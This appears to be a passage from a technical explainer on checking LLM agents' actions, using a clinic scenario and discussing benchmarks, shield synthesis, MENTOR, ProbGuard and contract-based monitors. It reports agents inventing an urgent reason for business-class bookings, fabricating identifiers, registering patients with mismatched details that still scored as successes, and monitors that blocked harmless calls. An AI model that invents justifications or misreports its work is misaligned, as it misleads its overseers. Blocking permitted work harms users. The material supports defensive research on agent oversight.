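Claude Opus 4.6 answered every active version correctly but applied an absent condition in 18% of its answers to the other versions, and it ranked fourth out of ten for selectivity. Its average accuracy over both versions was 91%. DeepSeek V4 Pro ranked first for selectivity, about level with the human raters, though the raters' score is inflated because their judgements determined which pairs stayed in the test. GPT-5.4 had a selectivity of 0.61, and Llama 4 Scout came last with 0.41.

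All ten models applied absent conditions more often than they missed real ones. The two errors are distributed differently across the kinds of condition, as these average percentages show:

| Kind of condition | Example | HOB: correct when active | CORE-100: constrained option when active | CORE-100: constrained option when removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Presence | the car must be at the car wash | 61.5 | 72.9 | 18.8 |
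| Capability | a person can't carry a sofa | 91.0 | 92.3 | 20.6 |
| Validity | a car with a flat tyre isn't fit to drive | 93.3 | 99.5 | 21.5 |
| Scope | a petrol station doesn't repair tyres | 83.9 | 99.6 | 21.4 |
| Procedure | the shop is closed | 81.7 | 99.7 | 28.0 |

Over-application is common in every row. Missed conditions are concentrated in the first row, where the models vary a lot. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro missed no presence conditions in CORE-100, while GPT-5.4 missed more than half.

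An extractor can cause a false permit if it misses a condition, or a false block if it imagines one. CORE-100 doesn't measure extraction directly, because the models it tests give everyday advice rather than write formal facts. It also excludes cases where the condition was uncertain or disputed, including some medical ones. Ms Lindqvist's requests are closer to the excluded cases, so they may well be harder.

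### Impossible requests

*Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, July 2026) tests a more extreme kind of hidden condition. In each of the 1,145 prompts in its benchmark, SaliTrap, a user asks for help with something impossible, such as carrying water in a slotted spoon or filling a battery-powered car at a petrol station. The prompts also contain numbers that might lead a model to calculate an answer. A model succeeds if it points out the problem and doesn't produce a plan.

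Claude Opus 4.7 scored highest, at 54.8%, followed by GPT-5.5 at 45.5%. Eight of the 12 models scored below 30%. The hardest problems involved unsuitable surroundings or tools that lack a necessary property, with average scores of about 23% and 22% respectively, against 31% for the other two kinds. GPT-5.5, however, did best on the tool problems.

Some models noticed the problem but carried on anyway, as GLM-5.1 did on 44% of all prompts. When the researchers took such cases from four models and asked about the relevant fact again without the original task, each model answered correctly more than 90% of the time. As with Jo's follow-up question, the models had the relevant knowledge, but it didn't determine their original answers.

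The low scores are weak evidence of how often models fail in ordinary use, because the researchers selected prompts that a strong model had already failed. Every prompt also contains a trap, so a model that raised a plausible objection to every request would score very well. Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 came out in April 2026, and the CORE-100 results are from July, so the strongest models of late 2026 may do better on both tests.

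### Prompts that seem to help

Jo raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's share of correct answers to the car wash question from 0% to 30% by supplying facts about the user, including that the car was parked in the driveway. Making the model write out the situation, the task, the action and the result raised the share to 85% without any new facts. The model described the task as getting the car to the car wash in all 17 correct answers, and as getting the person there in the three wrong ones. This suggests that an extractor should state the goal of a request before it lists the relevant facts. Wu and colleagues also improved the results of both models they tried on SaliTrap by telling the models to first check whether the task was feasible.

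Neither study can distinguish a model that understands the problem better from one that has become more cautious. Li and colleagues tried three similar prompts on four models with the CORE-100 pairs. Telling DeepSeek R1 to break the goal into steps raised its selectivity by 0.04, the only statistically reliable improvement among the 12 combinations of prompt and model. Asking GPT-5.4 to list the necessary conditions first had seemed to clearly improve its results on HOB, but on CORE-100 it left p_A almost unchanged and raised p_R by 0.05. A fourth prompt, which asked models to imagine that the most salient resource was unavailable, raised DeepSeek R1's p_R by 0.31 and cut its selectivity from 0.84 to 0.53. A test with only active conditions would not have shown either change.

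### Pairs for the clinic

The clinic could test its extractor in the same way, using two versions of Ms Lindqvist's file. The original contains her husband's request and a letter from a women's refuge. In the second version, the letter comes from a women's choir and she has moved to be nearer to rehearsals. If the extractor sets `serious_concern` to true only in the original, the letter has made the difference. If it sets it to true in both, it may be flagging any request from a husband.

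Over-application matters more when real dangers are rare. Suppose 10 of every 1,000 requests hide a danger, and an extractor has the same rates as Claude Opus 4.6 in CORE-100. It flags all ten, along with 18% of the 990 harmless requests, or about 178, so only about one flag in 19 marks a real danger. Staff who must review every flagged request may start approving them without reading the file. The rates for medical records could be quite different, but a test must include harmless requests to measure these false alarms.

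The grader of such a test needs instructions that match each version. Li and colleagues had GPT-5.4 grade answers to CORE-100 prompts. When the grading instructions for the edited versions still described the original hidden condition, GPT-5.4 marked 95 of 96 correct answers as wrong. It made no mistakes when the instructions gave only the question and the correct answer.

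## Shields: computing which actions to block

The clinic's checker permits a proposed action if the state that would follow satisfies Rule A. Even with a perfect model and extractor, this check can come too late, because an action may lead to a state that satisfies the rule but leaves no reliable way to prevent a later violation. A shield blocks such actions. A program computes the shield from the rule and the world model, usually before the agent starts work.

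### Traffic lights and water tanks

The idea of a shield comes from hardware design. A chip can be too complex for anyone to prove that it always behaves correctly, so Bloem, Könighofer and colleagues (2015), in *Shield Synthesis*, proposed attaching a small component, the shield, that watches the chip's inputs and outputs. The shield changes an output only when necessary to enforce a few critical rules. Engineers then need to certify only the shield.

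Their example is a controller for the traffic lights where a farm road crosses a highway. The two roads must never have green lights at the same time, both must have red lights when an emergency vehicle approaches, and both must be red for an interval before the green light passes from one road to the other. Their program computed a shield for these rules in a fraction of a second. The program needed no description of how cars behave, because the rules refer only to the controller's own signals.

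In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) applied shields to agents that learn by trial and error, and added a model of the environment. In one example, an agent controls the valve of a 100-litre water tank that must neither overflow nor run dry. An open valve lets in 1 to 2 litres per second, between 0 and 1 litre per second flows out, and the valve has to stay in each position for at least three seconds. The shield blocks the agent from opening the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres. At 94 litres, three seconds of maximum inflow with no outflow would fill the tank, a danger that a check covering only the next second would miss.

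Most monitoring programs look only at what has happened so far and step in when the next event would break a rule. Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2022) point out in *Correct-by-Construction Runtime Enforcement in AI* that intervening then may be too late for a learning agent. To intervene earlier, a shield needs information about what the environment can do.

### A game against the environment

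The calculation treats the situation as a game between the agent and its environment, which stands for everything outside the agent's control, including staff, other programs and luck. On each turn the agent picks an action, and the environment picks one of the outcomes that the model allows. (In the original papers the environment moves first, which changes the details of the calculation but not the idea.) The agent loses if the game ever reaches a state that breaks the rule.

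Write Post(*s*, *a*) for the set of states that could follow when the agent takes action *a* in state *s*. Then

```
W₀    =  all states that satisfy the rule
Wₖ₊₁  =  the states s in Wₖ with at least one action a such that Post(s, a) ⊆ Wₖ
W     =  the set that remains when a round removes nothing

the shield permits a in s   exactly when   Post(s, a) ⊆ W
```

The program starts with the set of all acceptable states and removes each state in which every action has at least one outcome outside the set. A state that passed this test before may fail it after others are removed, so the program repeats the test until it removes no more states. It must eventually stop because there are only finitely many states. The set that remains, W, is called the winning region.

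Solving such a game takes time proportional to its number of states and transitions, and a model with 50 true-or-false fluents has 2⁵⁰ states, or about 10¹⁵. Designers therefore keep only the fluents that matter for the rule. Könighofer and colleagues also describe shields that analyze only the next few steps while the agent is running, and shields that check the joint actions of several agents. A joint shield would stop two agents from each deleting one of the last two copies of an allergy list.

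### Rule A in five states

Suppose Ms Lindqvist's allergy list is in folder F, and folder G holds a readable copy. A clean-up program on the clinic's server looks for copies whose original is missing. It marks such a copy the first time it finds it and deletes it the next time. Restoring the original cancels the mark. The agent can wait, delete a folder or restore F from the backup, but a restoration may fail and change nothing. The clean-up program may or may not run after each action.

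Five states are enough to describe this: Both, F only, G only, Marked (G has the only readable copy, and the clean-up program has marked it) and Lost. Only Lost breaks Rule A. These are the possible outcomes of each action:

| State | `wait` | `delete(F)` | `delete(G)` | `restore(F)` |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | Both | G only, Marked | F only | – |
| F only | F only | Lost | – | – |
| G only | G only, Marked | – | Lost | Both, G only, Marked |
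| Marked | Marked, Lost | – | Lost | Both, Marked, Lost |

The calculation takes three rounds:

```
W₀  =  { Both, F only, G only, Marked }
W₁  =  { Both, F only, G only }       every action in Marked can end in Lost
W₂  =  { Both, F only }               every action in G only can end in Marked or Lost
W₃  =  { Both, F only }               the agent can safely wait in either state
```

In Both, the shield permits the agent to wait or delete G but blocks `delete(F)`. The checker that looks only at the next state would permit `delete(F)`, because G still holds a readable copy afterwards.

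The result depends heavily on the outcomes listed in the table. If the model's author forgets that a restoration can fail, then `restore(F)` always leads from Marked to Both. Marked is then not removed in the first round, no state is ever removed, and the shield permits `delete(F)`. Forgetting the clean-up program has the same effect, since the agent could then leave the list in G indefinitely. The failed restoration is an instance of the qualification problem. Leaving out the clean-up program repeats the mistake of assuming that only the listed actions change a folder.

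### The theorem and its two conditions

Write f(*w*) for the model state that correctly describes a real situation *w*. The guarantee can then be stated as follows:

```
Suppose the agent starts in a situation whose model state is in W, and

(1) whenever action a can turn situation w into w′, f(w′) is in Post(f(w), a)
(2) in every situation w, the state given to the shield is f(w)

Then an agent that takes only permitted actions never breaks the rule.
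```

Every state in W has at least one permitted action, so the agent never gets stuck. All the modelled outcomes of a permitted action are in W, and by condition 1 the real outcome is among them. By condition 2 the shield identifies the new state correctly, so the same argument applies to the next step. The agent therefore stays in W, where every state satisfies the rule.

Condition 1 requires the model to include every real outcome but allows it to include outcomes that never happen, which is why the water tank's shield works with rough ranges for the flow. Alshiekh and colleagues also proved that their shield blocks an action only if, in some environment that fits the model, taking that action could lead to a violation whatever the agent did afterwards. Extra outcomes can therefore make a shield stricter, and if the model allowed anything to follow any action, the shield would block every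 action.

Alshiekh and colleagues prove that the rule can fail only after the environment has done something the model excludes. Their construction treats such an event as a win for the shield, which then no longer has to prevent anything. That makes sense mathematically, because the guarantee covers only environments that fit the model. In a clinic, it would be better to monitor for such events and stop the agent when one occurs.

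Condition 2 is easy to take for granted when a sensor reports the water level, but in the clinic it requires the extractor to read every relevant letter correctly. Condition 1 is hard to meet even without a language model. Könighofer and colleagues write that a shield needs a model of "all safety-relevant dynamics" of the environment, and they list obtaining models of large systems among the field's open challenges. If nothing is known about the dynamics, no method can guarantee that even the first step is safe.

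### MENTOR: a shield for tool calls

*MENTOR* applies the same kind of game to LLM agents that have to follow a written manual. In its running example, an agent books business trips. It must check the distance before booking anything, may not book a flight for a trip under 500 km, and may book business class only if the traveller has an urgent reason and economy is full. Without a shield, agents often invented an urgent reason or never booked anything.

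Before the agent starts, a language model translates the manual into two kinds of rule. Temporal logic handles the order of calls and the duties that the agent must eventually fulfil, and a separate set of constraints handles the arguments. Here *x* is where the trip starts and *y* where it ends:

```
order:      no booking for (x, y) until check_distance(x, y)
duty:       eventually a successful booking for (x, y)
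argument:   class = business  →  business_allowed(x, y)
```

A second language model writes sample histories of tool calls and labels each one compliant or not. A program compares these labels with the verdicts of the formal rules. When they differ, the translator either revises the rules or disputes the label. A third model settles any remaining disagreements.

Another program then turns the temporal rules into a game in which the agent chooses calls and the environment chooses their results. Each position in the game records what the rules still require. A "strategy template" marks the unsafe calls at each position, which either break a rule immediately or make a later violation unavoidable. It also marks the calls that make progress on an unfulfilled duty.

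The rules can't refer directly to ordinary text, so MENTOR's labelling model turns the user's request into a formal event and assigns each free-text result at most one label, such as "at least 500 km", from a short list. When the shield blocks a call, the agent sees the sentence of the manual that the call would have violated and a call it could make instead. For example, if the agent asks for business class without a valid reason, the shield suggests the same booking in economy. The shield also stops the agent from finishing while a duty is open, but only until a preset number of calls is reached. If the model's internals are accessible, the shield can also prevent the model from writing the name of a forbidden tool.

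### How much the shield helped

The researchers ran every task five times and calculated Pass^5, the estimated probability that all five runs succeed. A run has to comply with the manual to count as a success. These are the results, as percentages, for two commercial models on the MANTRA benchmark:

| Tasks | GPT-5.4 mini, no shield | GPT-5.4 mini, shield | Claude Haiku 4.5, no shield | Claude Haiku 4.5, shield |
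|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operations | 62 | 77 | 64 | 72 |
| Sneaky Sasquatch | 49 | 63 | 58 | 72 |
| Retail | 21 | 40 | 23 | 26 |
| Airline | 34 | 61 | 55 | 64 |

The standard errors are 5 to 8 points, so Haiku's gain on retail tasks could easily be due to chance. Still, the shield helped in all eight comparisons, and it often helped weak models most. On banking tasks from another benchmark, it raised the score of a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, from 0% to 76%.

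It seems to matter whether a monitor suggests an alternative when it blocks an action. AgentSpec, a rule-based monitor, blocked an improper request for business class in 13 of 20 runs of one task without suggesting an alternative, and in five of those runs the agent never booked a flight. DynaGuard, which uses a language model as the judge, once blocked 50 calls in a row, including harmless searches, because it had misread the manual.

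MENTOR depends on strong language models too. Claude Opus 5 wrote the rules for the main tests. When Claude Sonnet wrote them instead, the share of operations tasks that the agent Qwen3 passed in all three runs fell from 64% to 34%. On retail tasks, it mattered less which model wrote the rules, and Qwen3 did slightly better with Sonnet's.

The labelling model can matter even more. Qwen3 passed three out of three runs on 80% of the Sneaky Sasquatch tasks when GPT-4.1 did the labelling, but on only 2% when Llama 3.1 did. Without a shield, Qwen3 passed five out of five runs, a stricter test, on 33% of the tasks, so the shield with poor labels was much worse than no shield. Poor labels hardly affected the retail results. Labelling doesn't necessarily need a large model, since a 4-billion-parameter model trained on GPT-4.1's labels reached 68% on the Sneaky Sasquatch tasks.

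The scores combine violations with unfinished tasks, so they don't give a rate of false permits. The researchers also say that their translation loop does not guarantee correct rules, especially where the manual is ambiguous. Agreement with the sample histories is evidence that the rules match the manual, but a language model wrote those histories and may have misread the manual in the same way.

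### Rules about calls and rules about consequences

MENTOR works without a model of what a booking does to the world, because its rules concern the order of calls, their arguments and the results that tools report, all of which are in the log. Its game already allows for each result that the rules distinguish. The frame problem hardly arises either, since no later action can change the fact that the agent checked the distance at step three. Condition 1 of the theorem is therefore easy to meet, and most of the risk lies in the translation of the manual and the labels.

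Rules of this kind can be useful in a clinic. The researchers also ran MENTOR on a patient-intake benchmark, in which the agent looks up details such as a patient's insurance status and then registers the patient. The benchmark's scoring program didn't check the arguments of the agent's calls at all. When Qwen3 ran without a shield, 68% of the runs scored as successes had registered the patient with details that didn't match the agent's own look-ups. With the shield that gave advice, none of the successful runs had such a mismatch, because one rule required the details to match.

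Writing such rules also takes fairly little work. He and colleagues spent a few hours on each of their three benchmarks, mostly reading the policy and checking the language model's drafts.

Rule B can largely take this form. A shield can require that a look-up has found Ms Lindqvist's consent and that no later event records a withdrawal, although a person or program still has to read the letter. Rule A is about consequences, so a log of tool calls isn't enough to check it. Two clinics could have identical logs, but `delete(F)` would be safe in one and dangerous in the other because only the second runs the clean-up program. Most rules against causing harm have the same problem. GRACE's guard has a related difficulty when it must decide whether a phone call counts as reporting a risk.

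A designer could turn Rule A into a rule about calls by adding a tool:

```
delete(x)  only if the latest check_copies(x) returned "another lasting copy exists"
```

A shield can enforce this exactly. But somebody has to program `check_copies` and know that G won't last once F is gone, so the effects model is now inside the tool. This may still be worthwhile, because the tool can inspect the real disk just before the deletion, whereas a formal model may be months out of date. The theorem would guarantee only that the agent runs the check and acts on the result, even if the result is wrong.

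### Probabilities instead of worst cases

An ordinary shield treats a restoration that fails once in 200 attempts the same as one that fails every other time. Könighofer and colleagues describe probabilistic shields, which calculate, for each action, the probability that the agent can keep the rule afterwards. They block an action if this probability is too low, either in absolute terms or compared with the alternatives.

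Suppose the threshold is 0.999, and the agent wants to delete F temporarily. It would have time for two attempts to restore F before the clean-up program deleted the copy in G. If the attempts fail independently, the list is lost with probability

```
(1/200)²  =  1/40,000
```

and the shield permits the deletion. But if the cause of failure is a corrupt backup, the second attempt will fail whenever the first does. The risk is then 1 in 200, and the shield should block the deletion. A model that considers only the current state will get this wrong unless one of its fluents records whether the backup is corrupt.

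*ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2026) estimates the probabilities from records of an agent's past behaviour. Experts first choose the true-or-false facts that define a state, such as whether the stove is on and whether the agent is in the kitchen. The system then counts how often one state follows another. In a household example, the stove came on in 31 of the 184 recorded steps that began with the stove off and the agent in the kitchen, which gives a probability of 16.85%. A transition that never appears in the records still gets a small probability, unless the experts have ruled it out. While the agent runs, the system calculates the probability that the agent will stay out of unsafe states, and intervenes if this drops below a threshold.

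For household agents, intervening with a new prompt reduced unsafe behaviour by 65.37%, and the agents still completed 80.4% as many tasks as they had without the monitor. The strictest setting, which halts the agent, reduced unsafe behaviour by 93.60%, but the agents completed fewer tasks than with the new prompt. In driving simulations, the monitor used a threshold that produced no false alarms and warned of violations up to 15.84 seconds in advance.

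These results are useful for hazards that build up gradually, like an unattended stove. However, the learned model describes what the agent and its surroundings usually do, while the game behind an ordinary shield covers everything the agent might do. An operator who replaces the underlying language model may need to collect new records. A clinic would also have few records of the rare events it most wants to prevent.

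### The cost of blocking

Blocking actions is of limited use if the agent can't finish its work safely. In an experiment described in a survey by Dantas and colleagues, checks caught up to 94% of unsafe actions, but the share of tasks finished safely and correctly seldom reached 5%. Dantas and colleagues rate the certainty of this evidence as "Very Low", the lowest of four grades, because it comes from a single study with methodological limitations and a narrow set of tasks.

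That study is Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026), in *The Verifier Tax*. They ran two fairly small open models on simulated airline and retail tasks, for a total of 2,970 runs. Their verifier was the same language model as the agent, with a prompt that told it to check each action against the policy, so the result doesn't directly test a symbolic shield. The figure of 94% applies to one model, GPT-OSS-20B, on the retail tasks. These are the percentages of tasks completed:

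| Model and tasks | Completed, no verifier | Completed, verifier | Completed safely, no verifier | Completed safely, verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 22.7 | 23.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, retail | 21.2 | 21.5 | 0.0 | 0.6 |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | 28.7 | 25.3 | 0.7 | 4.7 |
| GLM-4-9B, retail | 4.9 | 5.5 | 2.6 | 2.9 |

In the table, the rate of safe success (SSR) was already close to zero without the verifier, and it stayed the same or rose slightly with it. The table therefore doesn't support Dantas and colleagues' summary of the finding, "Enforcement reduces SSR". The clear drawback was extra computation, since the agents with verifiers used 2.0 to 2.8 times as many tokens.

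Rates of safe success were low mainly because agents made up identifiers. In one run, a user didn't want to give personal details, so the agent looked up a "John Doe" with the postcode 12345, and the simulated tool accepted this. The verifier probably missed most of these cases, since Sah and colleagues note that it is hard to tell from text alone where an identifier came from. They propose a program that rejects any identifier that hasn't appeared in an earlier tool result. MENTOR's constraints can express this rule about the history of calls.

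Other results suggest that blocking needn't reduce task success if the agent gets a usable alternative. Dantas and colleagues report that Agent-C, which steers the model to a compliant call while the model is still writing, raised GPT-5's compliance from 83.7% to 100% and its task success from 66.1% to 70.6%. The gains with MENTOR and with the verified plans of He and colleagues also support this. All of these gains require a permitted way to complete the task. If Ms Lindqvist hasn't consented to a disclosure and nobody can reach her, the agent should leave the request unfinished, and a benchmark that counts this as a failure will make a good shield appear to reduce task success.

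## Which model errors make a check unsafe, and how designs guard against them

A shield can permit several ways for an agent to finish its work and still be wrong about which of them are safe. Every world model contains errors. Some let a harmful action through, while others only restrict the agent unnecessarily, and an accuracy score weights both kinds equally.

### Errors sorted by consequence

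| Error in the model | Clinic case | Usual result |
|---|---|---|
| Omitted harmful effect | The entry for `delete` ignores charts that link into the folder | false permit |
| Invented harmful effect | The entry for `send` removes the record from its folder, as if the clinic were posting the original | false block |
| Invented protective effect | The entry for `delete` first saves a copy to the backup, which the real tool doesn't do | false permit |
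| Omitted precondition of a protective action | `restore` needs a decryption key that the clinic has lost, so a deletion that looks reversible is permanent | false permit |
| Invented precondition | The entry for `delete` requires the folder to be ten years old, though the clinic has no such limit | false block |
| Missing fluent | The model has no term for a person whom a patient is hiding from | the same verdict for a dangerous relative and a harmless one, so one of them is wrong |
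| Wrong state label | The extractor records a withdrawn consent as current, or overlooks a valid one | false permit in the first case, false block in the second |

Omitting a real harm from the model, or including a protection that doesn't exist, can cause a false permit. The opposite errors, including a nonexistent harm or omitting a real protection, can cause a false block. Adding to a model can therefore make a check less safe. An omitted precondition matters mainly when the check's result depends on the action succeeding, as it may with `restore` but not with `send`.

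Small error rates add up over a long task. As an illustration with made-up numbers, suppose an agent takes 20 actions, and each independently has a 2% chance that the model omits a harmful effect. The chance of at least one omission is

```
1 − 0.98^20  ≈  0.33
```

Real errors are rarely independent. Twenty calls to `delete` are all checked against the same entry in the model, so the checks are probably all correct or all wrong. An agent that keeps trying until something passes can also increase the risk that a harmful action gets through. If it has ten ways to free disk space, all of them harmful, and the checker correctly blocks nine, the agent may well end up using the tenth.

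### Erring in the safe direction

Critics of formal models often point out that no model is exact. The best reply is that a model used to keep a rule doesn't need to be exact, as long as its errors all lie on the safe side:

```
outcomes:     real outcomes of an action        ⊆  its outcomes in the model
protections:  protective actions in the model   ⊆  protective actions that really work
```

A model can safely exaggerate what the environment can do and understate what the agent can do. If the agent has a strategy that keeps the rule in the model, the same strategy will keep it in reality, where the environment can do less and the agent can do more. The theorem about shields relies on the first kind of error, exaggerating the environment. It also covers much of the second if the model treats "the action fails and nothing changes" as a possible outcome.

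This answers much of the qualification problem. A restoration can fail in more ways than anyone could list, but only a few possible results matter for Rule A. If three folders hold copies of an allergy list, each copy is either readable or unreadable afterwards, which makes eight possible results. An author can include all eight without knowing that licences or decryption keys can cause a failure.

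Allowing all eight after every action would make the check block everything, so the author has to rule some out and give a reason for each exclusion. For example, `send` can't damage a folder if its account has only read access. The author now has to justify a short list of things that can't go wrong instead of listing everything that could. That seems much more manageable, and an outsider can audit it.

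The reply is weaker for positive duties. Suppose the clinic adds a rule that the agent must send an unconscious patient's allergies to the treating doctor. If the model wrongly requires recipients to be in the clinic's address book, and the doctor isn't in it, the checker blocks the message and the doctor prescribes penicillin to someone who is allergic to it. Under Rule B alone, that error would only have been a nuisance. With both rules in force, neither direction of error is safe, because overstating the risk of a leak can break the duty to help and understating it can break confidentiality. A designer can partly restore a safe direction by changing the duty to something the checker never needs to block, such as alerting a nurse within a minute, provided that a nurse is on shift.

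Pessimism also cannot make up for a term missing from the model, because it only adds outcomes built from the model's existing fluents. If those fluents describe only folders and consents, no combination of them can express "her husband learns where she lives".

### Learning only from what has worked

One way to get a model with errors on the safe side is to learn it from records. Stern and Juba (2017), in *Efficient, Safe, and Probably Approximately Complete Learning of Action Models*, start from a set of successfully executed plans, with the full state recorded before and after each action. Their learner assumes the most demanding preconditions that fit the records:

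```
preconditions:  every fact that held before all recorded uses of the action
effects:        every fact that became true in some recorded use
```

Suppose the clinic has records of three restorations of folder F. In all three, the folder was in the backup, the licence was current and a technician was logged in, so the learned model requires all three conditions. A fourth restoration, at night with no technician logged in, removes the technician requirement. The model still requires a current licence, even if nobody at the clinic had thought of it as a condition, as long as the records include whether the licence was current.

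Stern and Juba prove that whenever the learned model allows an action, the action is possible and has exactly the predicted result. This holds even if an effect never showed up in the records because the fact it makes true was already true. That fact was then true before every recorded use of the action, so the model requires it as a precondition, and the prediction is still right.

This guarantee holds from the first record. Further records only reduce false blocks, but it could take many to reduce them enough. For ten actions and 50 true-or-false facts, Stern and Juba's formula gives about 8,100 runs as enough for a 95% chance of learning a model that can solve at least 90% of similar problems. That is a worst-case bound, and it treats `delete(F)` and `delete(G)` as unrelated actions. *Safe Learning of Lifted Action Models* (Juba, Le and Stern, 2021) extends the method to actions with parameters,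 so deleting one folder provides information about deleting any other. On twelve standard planning domains, its learner needed at most two recorded runs to find the true model. The paper also proves that the original method is no stricter than necessary, since no other safe model that fits the records allows a plan that its model blocks, and shows that the new method shares this property. *Action Model Learning with Guarantees* (2024) instead computes a compact description of all the models that fit the demonstrations, the most pessimistic of which never allows a wrong step.

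The proofs assume that the learner sees the whole state, that each action has one definite result, and that its effects don't depend on circumstances. Juba and colleagues consider these assumptions reasonable for video games and for warehouses with many reliable sensors. A clinic's restorations sometimes fail for no recorded reason, which violates the second assumption.

If the clinic has only ever deleted folders that no chart links into, the original method prevents the broken link. It makes "no chart links into F" a precondition of `delete(F)`, and the checker then blocks the dangerous deletion because nobody has tried one like it. The version with parameters would miss the danger because it uses only facts about an action's own arguments, and the allergy list isn't an argument of `delete(folder)`. A designer could fix this by adding a fluent for "something links into this folder", but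 would first have to think of it.

### Marking what might be wrong

Without good records, a modeler can at least mark which parts of the model are doubtful. In *Synthesizing Robust Plans under Incomplete Domain Models*, Nguyen, Kambhampati and Do (2011) let modelers annotate an action with possible preconditions and effects, each with a probability. K annotations give 2^K complete models, one for each combination of annotations that could turn out to be true. A plan's robustness is the total probability of the models in which it works.

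In their example, a two-step plan has three doubtful points, so there are eight possible models, and the plan succeeds in six of them. If each doubtful point is equally likely to be true or false, the plan's robustness is 6/8, or 0.75. If the author thinks one of the possible preconditions is 90% likely to be real, the robustness drops to 0.55.

A checker could use the same annotations more strictly, by permitting an action only if it keeps the rule in every model. If the extractor wrote that `delete` possibly makes linked lists unreadable, the checker would block the deletion of a linked folder until someone had settled whether it does. By contrast, most approaches to planning with incomplete models assume the most favourable case, in which possible preconditions don't need to hold and actions delete nothing, according to *Heuristic Approaches for Goal Recognition in Incomplete Domain Models*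 (2018). The method in *Domain Concretization from Examples* (2020) generates candidate models and looks for the plan most likely to reach the goal across them. This is sensible for completing a task, but a plan that reaches its goal in every candidate model can still do harm in all of them.

Designs can handle an extractor's uncertainty about the state in a similar way. *Bridging Learned Visual Perception and Symbolic Belief-Space Planning via Probabilistic Grounding* (2026) compares a planner that uses only the most probable state with one that checks its plan against a set of likely states whose probabilities sum to at least a threshold θ. The second planner has at most a 1 − θ chance of taking an action whose preconditions it hasn't verified.

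Suppose the extractor gives a 90% probability that Ms Lindqvist's letter agrees to disclosure, 8% that it agrees only to treatment, and 2% that it means something else. A checker that uses only the most likely reading sends the record, with a 10% chance that the reading is wrong. With θ = 0.95, the checker has to consider the first two readings, and it blocks the message because the second doesn't include consent to disclosure. The bound is only as reliable as the probabilities, and a language model may assign a high probability to a wrong reading.

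All of this assumes that somebody can identify the doubtful parts of the model. Nguyen and colleagues say that experts often can, even when they can't complete it. But the dead link in Ms Lindqvist's chart was dangerous because nobody doubted the entry for `delete`.

### Saving caution for irreversible actions

Checking everything strictly is expensive, and it can even stop an agent from checking. Huang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy agentic lunar robotics*, ran into this with simulated rovers that repair equipment and deliver cargo at a lunar base. A language model plans the work, and the safety argument assumes nothing about how good its plans are. The inventory may be wrong too. The program that executes the plans applies a different standard to each of two kinds of action:

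```
reversible:    run it unless some precondition is known to be false
irreversible:  run it only if every precondition is known to be true
```

The rover loses some seconds if it reaches for a spare part that isn't there, but it permanently ruins the connector if it pulls a module out of a powered unit. Before an irreversible action, the program therefore works out which set of observations would settle every open precondition with the least effort, and makes those observations. An inconclusive sensor reading leaves a fact open.

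In 21,000 fast simulated trials with accurate observations, the rovers never took an irreversible action on a false precondition. Under a rule that let them act on any assumption not known to be false, they took such actions in about 7% of trials, mostly because the rover hadn't checked the precondition, not because of false records.

A uniformly strict rule was as safe as the mixed rule but slower. In detailed physics simulations, the median run under the mixed rule took 1.10 times as long as the fastest run on the same mission, compared with 1.50 times under the strict rule. The strict rule also got stuck in 328 of the fast trials, nearly all of them when the contents of the rover's gripper were uncertain. The rover needed an empty gripper to read a part's label. Under the strict rule, it could empty the gripper only by putting the part down on a surface known to be free, and checking that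 required reading a label. The mixed rule let the rover put the part down without this check and observe the result.

The proof assumes accurate observations, so Huang and colleagues also tested inaccurate ones. With up to 2% of observations wrong, there were no hazardous actions. At 5% there were 2 in 1,000 trials, and at 10% there were 4. A wrong reading does harm only if it determines whether a precondition of an irreversible action is judged to be met. The rover's sensors were wrong 0.72% of the time in the physics simulations, but a language model reading letters may be wrong considerably more often.

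The clinic would have to examine its own tools before copying these two categories. The safety proof assumes that each action changes only what its entry lists, and that a reversible action attempted on a false assumption changes nothing. A `restore` that overwrites existing folders therefore belongs with `delete` and `send`. Sorting the tools is also a modelling step, and a mistake in it removes the protection.

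Unlisted conditions are much less worrying when the sorting is right. In six missions, a reset kept failing because of a condition that the formal model didn't link to resets, such as a closed cooling shutter. These failures didn't affect the safety proof, and the language model found a repair in all 18 basic test runs.

### Watching for departures from the model

A program can also compare the world with the model while the agent works. *ModelPlex* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2016) combines proofs made in advance with run-time checks that a physical system still behaves as the model predicts.

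Detecting that a model no longer fits helps little unless the agent has a safe way to respond. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Formal Methods* (Fulton and Platzer, 2018), a learning agent normally chooses among actions that have been proved safe. If observations stop fitting the model, the agent stops pursuing efficiency and tries to return to conditions the model covers. The test case is a car's adaptive cruise control. A later paper, *Verifiably Safe Off-Model Reinforcement Learning*, extends the guarantees to settings where the agent must consider several candidate models.

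A car that brakes harder than expected can often still correct its distance, but the clinic's agent can't correct a record it has already sent. Monitoring therefore suits errors that show early signs, and works only if the monitor measures those signs. If the clean-up program marks a copy before deleting it, a monitor that checks for marks can stop the agent in time, while one that only checks whether the copy exists will detect the deletion too late.

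### Contracts that separate two kinds of failure

ContrAgent, which Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo (2026), in *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts*, introduced in September, applies this idea to tool calls. Each contract has an assumption about the environment and a guarantee about the agent. For the clinic, one might read:

```
assumption:  every answer from the backup service carries a valid checksum
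guarantee:   no delete(x) until the backup service has confirmed a copy of x
```

In the usual logic of contracts, an agent can't violate its guarantee once the assumption has failed. Under this rule, a corrupt answer from the backup service would leave the agent free to delete anything. ContrAgent avoids this by tracking the assumption and the guarantee separately and rejecting any event that permanently breaks either one. It also reports which one failed, so the clinic knows whether to repair the backup service or look into the agent. It can withhold a bad tool result from the agent but can't undo what the tool has already done.

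Xiao and colleagues tested live enforcement on customer-service tasks in seven areas, including banking and healthcare. Some tasks were allowed under the written procedure and others weren't. These are the average percentages with Gemini 2.5 Flash as the agent:

| Safeguard | Allowed tasks completed | Forbidden tasks correctly refused |
|---|---|---|
| None, and no procedure in the prompt | 91 | 32 |
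| Procedure in the prompt | 64 | 94 |
| Second language model judges each call | 24 | 98 |
| ContrAgent | 90 | 98 |

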